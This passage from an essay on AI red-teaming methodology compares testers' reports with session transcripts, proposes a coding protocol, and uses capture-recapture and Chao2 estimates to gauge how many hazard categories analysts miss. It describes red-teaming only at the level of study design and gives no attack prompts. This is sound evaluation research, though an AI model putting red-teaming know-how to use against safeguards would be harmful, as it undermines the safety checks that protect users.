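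The newer study also tested confidentiality and found violations in 50.9% of those scenarios. None of the 15 violations Iftikhar and colleagues identified concerns confidentiality, although the professional standards they used cover privacy. This is probably because the newer study tested confidentiality deliberately, while the subject may not have come up in the counselling sessions.

An expert who spends 20 minutes on each transcript would need about 333 hours to read 1,000 of them, and the psychiatrists' disagreements about severity suggest that one reader isn't enough. Ahmad and colleagues warn that working with harmful content can cause red teamers psychological harm, and people who read the transcripts presumably face some of the same risk.

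### Coders who explain their labels

A cheaper option is to keep lay coders but require a written reason for every label. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied what written comments can add, using 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts meant to make image generators produce harmful pictures. A diverse group of 637 lay people each reviewed about 50 pairs. They judged whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, rated its harmfulness, and could add a comment.

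Many of the 5,372 comments described problems and reasoning that the fixed labels didn't capture. Annotators found distorted faces frightening or took them as a sign of pain. Some objected to the prompt but considered the image harmless. Sometimes a striking feature such as nudity seemed to distract annotators from a stereotype in the same image, so Wang and colleagues suggest asking for a primary and a secondary label.

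Not every new theme deserves a hazard category. Fear came up 233 times in the comments. Violent images accounted for the largest share of these mentions, followed by images that annotators had judged harmless. A badly drawn hand, for example, may be unpleasant without harming anyone. Knowing why an image disturbed someone helps the analyst decide whether to add a category, such as "disturbing images of children", or treat the comment as a complaint about quality.

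Comments were optional, so the study doesn't show what would happen if coders had to explain every label. Annotators commented on 16.8% of the pairs they rated. A third of them never commented, while 14% commented more than 20 times each and so wrote at least a third of all the comments. The themes may therefore partly reflect the concerns of the few who commented most. In Weidinger and colleagues' exercise, which required reasons, the explanations revealed that a rule about fictional stories was unclear.

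Requiring reasons would slow coders down, and some would write "looks bad" to get to the next case. Wang and colleagues suggest using open comments selectively, or in a pilot that tests the labels. Giving a reason also doesn't supply knowledge a coder lacks. A lay coder who labeled the baclofen answer "no harm" might write "gives a clear dose and is polite". But a pharmacist checking the work could then see that nobody had assessed the dose, so coders should sometimes explain a "no harm" label too.

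### A protocol for coding both records

These arrangements improve one record at a time. A comparison of both records from the same sessions would have five steps:

1. The organiser gives every tester the same report form, stores every transcript, and notes which sessions produced no report.
2. One group of analysts codes only the reports and another codes only the transcripts. Neither group sees the other's material or categories.
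3. A person who coded neither record receives all the categories with their definitions, in random order and without their source, and maps them to one codebook.
4. The analysts investigate every category that came from only one record.
5. Experts read a random sample of the sessions that produced no report.

Hospital researchers have applied the same classification to different kinds of records. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of staff's incident reports but 16% of the problems reviewers found in patients' charts. For procedures and treatment, the figures were 7.7% and 40%. But all the charts belonged to patients who had died, so differences between the patients may explain much of the gap. The protocol avoids this problem because both records cover the same sessions.

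When a category appears only in the reports, the analysts should follow the link to the transcript. The coders may have failed to recognise the hazard, considered it harmless, or lacked information the tester had from outside the chat. When a category appears only in the transcripts, the analysts should ask the tester about it. The tester may have missed the problem or left it out, but may also explain that the coder was wrong and the answer was safe. Neither record should be assumed correct when the two disagree. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* similarly acknowledges that hospital reports may contain events that reviewers of the records missed.

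The sample in the last step measures how much the reports leave out. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sessions produced no report, and experts read 100 of these at random and find a problem in 15. The best estimate is that 120 of the 800 sessions (15%) contain an unreported problem, with a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 185. The experts should also read some of the 200 reported sessions, because a tester who wrote up one problem may have missed another.

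*Trust but verify* made a similar calculation for Zimbabwe's male circumcision programme. It found higher complication rates through active checks than in the official reports, and applied the new rates to three years of earlier procedures at six sites. Using a pooled rate, it estimated that staff could have missed 3,032 complications, with an interval of 2,044 to 4,419. Using a separate rate for each site, it estimated 3,431, with a wider interval of 1,483 to 8,070. An organiser who divides a small sample among many kinds of session will get similarly imprecise results.

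Random samples often miss rare categories. If a hazard occurs in only two of the 800 unreported sessions, a random sample of 100 has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them.

### Estimating the categories that both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later making a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018). Its simplest formula is:

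N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / n<sub>12</sub>

Let n<sub>1</sub> be the number of hazard categories found in the reports, n<sub>2</sub> the number found in the transcripts, and n<sub>12</sub> the number found in both. Suppose the reports yield 18 categories and the transcripts 24, with 12 in common. Together they yield 18 + 24 − 12 = 30 distinct categories. The estimated total is n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / n<sub>12</sub> = 18 × 24 / 12 = 36, so about six categories appear in neither source.

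An equivalent formula in *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* directly gives the number of categories both records missed. Multiplying the six categories found only in reports by the 12 found only in transcripts, then dividing by the 12 found in both, again gives six.

The simple formula is biased for small numbers, and Chapman's version reduces the bias:

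N = (n<sub>1</sub> + 1)(n<sub>2</sub> + 1) / (n<sub>12</sub> + 1) − 1

The estimated total is (19 × 25 / 13) − 1, or about 35.5 categories. The standard error is about 3.8, so a 95% interval runs from 28 to 43. Since the analysts have seen 30 categories, they may have missed none or as many as 13, even if every assumption behind the method holds.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four assumptions for two samples: the population stays the same, researchers recognise marked individuals correctly, the samples are independent, and every individual has the same chance of capture. Coding the same sessions both times satisfies the first assumption, because the set of conversations doesn't change.

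The second condition is harder to meet with categories than with fish, because deciding whether two categories match takes judgement. The table gives the simple estimate when a lenient, a moderate and a strict judge match the same two lists.

| Categories judged the same | Seen in total | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27 | 28.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| 9 | 33 | 48 | 15 |

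Analysts should therefore have two people match the lists separately and publish both estimates.

The assumption of equal chances fails if some hazards are obvious in both records. Suppose ten of the 12 shared categories are so obvious that both groups were bound to find them. We should then exclude those ten when estimating how many subtle hazards both groups missed. That leaves eight categories in the reports and 14 in the transcripts, with two in common, so the estimate for subtle hazards is 8 × 14 / 2 = 56. Adding back the ten obvious ones gives 66 instead of 36. An estimate based on two matches is very unreliable, but the example shows how much the simple formula can underestimate the total.

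Disease researchers have the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, and *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* says that milder cases of whooping cough probably escape both testing and reporting. An estimate will also be too low if the transcript coders have read the testers' reports, because they will look for the same hazards.

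The formula instead overestimates the total when each record is suited to different hazards. Suppose the six categories found only in reports all require medical knowledge, and the 12 found only in transcripts are ones experts consider too ordinary to write up. If each group found every category of the kind it could recognise, the true total is 30, but the formula still gives 36. The pharmacist and the lay coder specialised in a similar way.

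Both errors can occur in one exercise, and the two lists alone can't show which is larger. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third. In red teaming, the third list could come from experts who read the transcripts without seeing the reports. That list wouldn't be fully independent either, since these experts would share the testers' training.

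Analysts can also estimate a minimum from one record by treating each session as a separate sample. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods for counting species to software testing, uses a formula known as Chao2:

minimum total ≈ S + Q<sub>1</sub>² / (2Q<sub>2</sub>)

S is the number of categories found so far, Q<sub>1</sub> the number that occurred in exactly one session, and Q<sub>2</sub> the number that occurred in exactly two. If eight of the 24 transcript categories occurred in one session and four in two, the minimum is 24 + 64/8 = 32. Many categories that occurred in only one session suggest that more remain to be found. This method doesn't require matching two lists, but it can't count hazards that the coders wouldn't recognise in any session.

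As a further check, researchers can put the sessions in random order and plot how many categories the coders have found after 50, 100, 200 and so on. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of failure types grows logarithmically, so each doubling of the data would add about the same number of types. But it also notes that existing catalogues of model errors give only final totals, so the measurement needed to test this is still missing.

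All these methods estimate how many hazard categories occurred in the sessions but the analysts missed, so the six missing categories don't include any that nobody tested.

### Separating the tester from the record

An organiser could separate the tester's effect on the categories from the effect of the type of record by having experts and lay testers attack the same system with the same instructions, time and report form. Analysts would then code both the report and the transcript from every session, which would fill all four cells of the table that sorts exercises by tester and record.

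The analysts shouldn't know whether an expert or a lay person ran the session. The organiser can remove names and job titles, but the analysts may still recognise an expert by the vocabulary. Asking them afterwards to guess who ran the session would show whether the blinding worked. The analysts will know whether they are reading a report or a transcript, so the person who matches the categories should see only their names and definitions.

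The experiment also needs both expert and lay coders for the transcripts. If only lay people coded them, an expert tester's well-chosen question about kidney disease could produce a dangerous answer that no coder recognised as dangerous, and the expert would seem to have found nothing that lay testers missed.

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Experts' and lay testers' transcripts, read by the same coders | What the testers got the system to do |
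| Reports and transcripts from the same sessions | What testers leave out of reports or add to them |
| Expert and lay coders' lists from the same transcripts | What the reader has to know |

Each record needs several analysts working alone, as in the usability studies. Suppose two analysts who read the same transcripts share 45% of their categories, while an analyst of the transcripts and an analyst of the reports share 25%. The 20-point gap would be evidence that the type of record affects which categories analysts derive.

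If 20 experts and 20 lay testers each held ten sessions, they would produce 400 transcripts. Two expert and two lay coders, each spending 20 minutes on every transcript, would need about 533 hours in total, not counting time to read the reports. The number of testers matters more than the number of sessions, because one person's sessions tend to resemble one another. A developer that has kept both the reports and the transcripts from a past expert exercise could start by comparing them, which needs no new testing.
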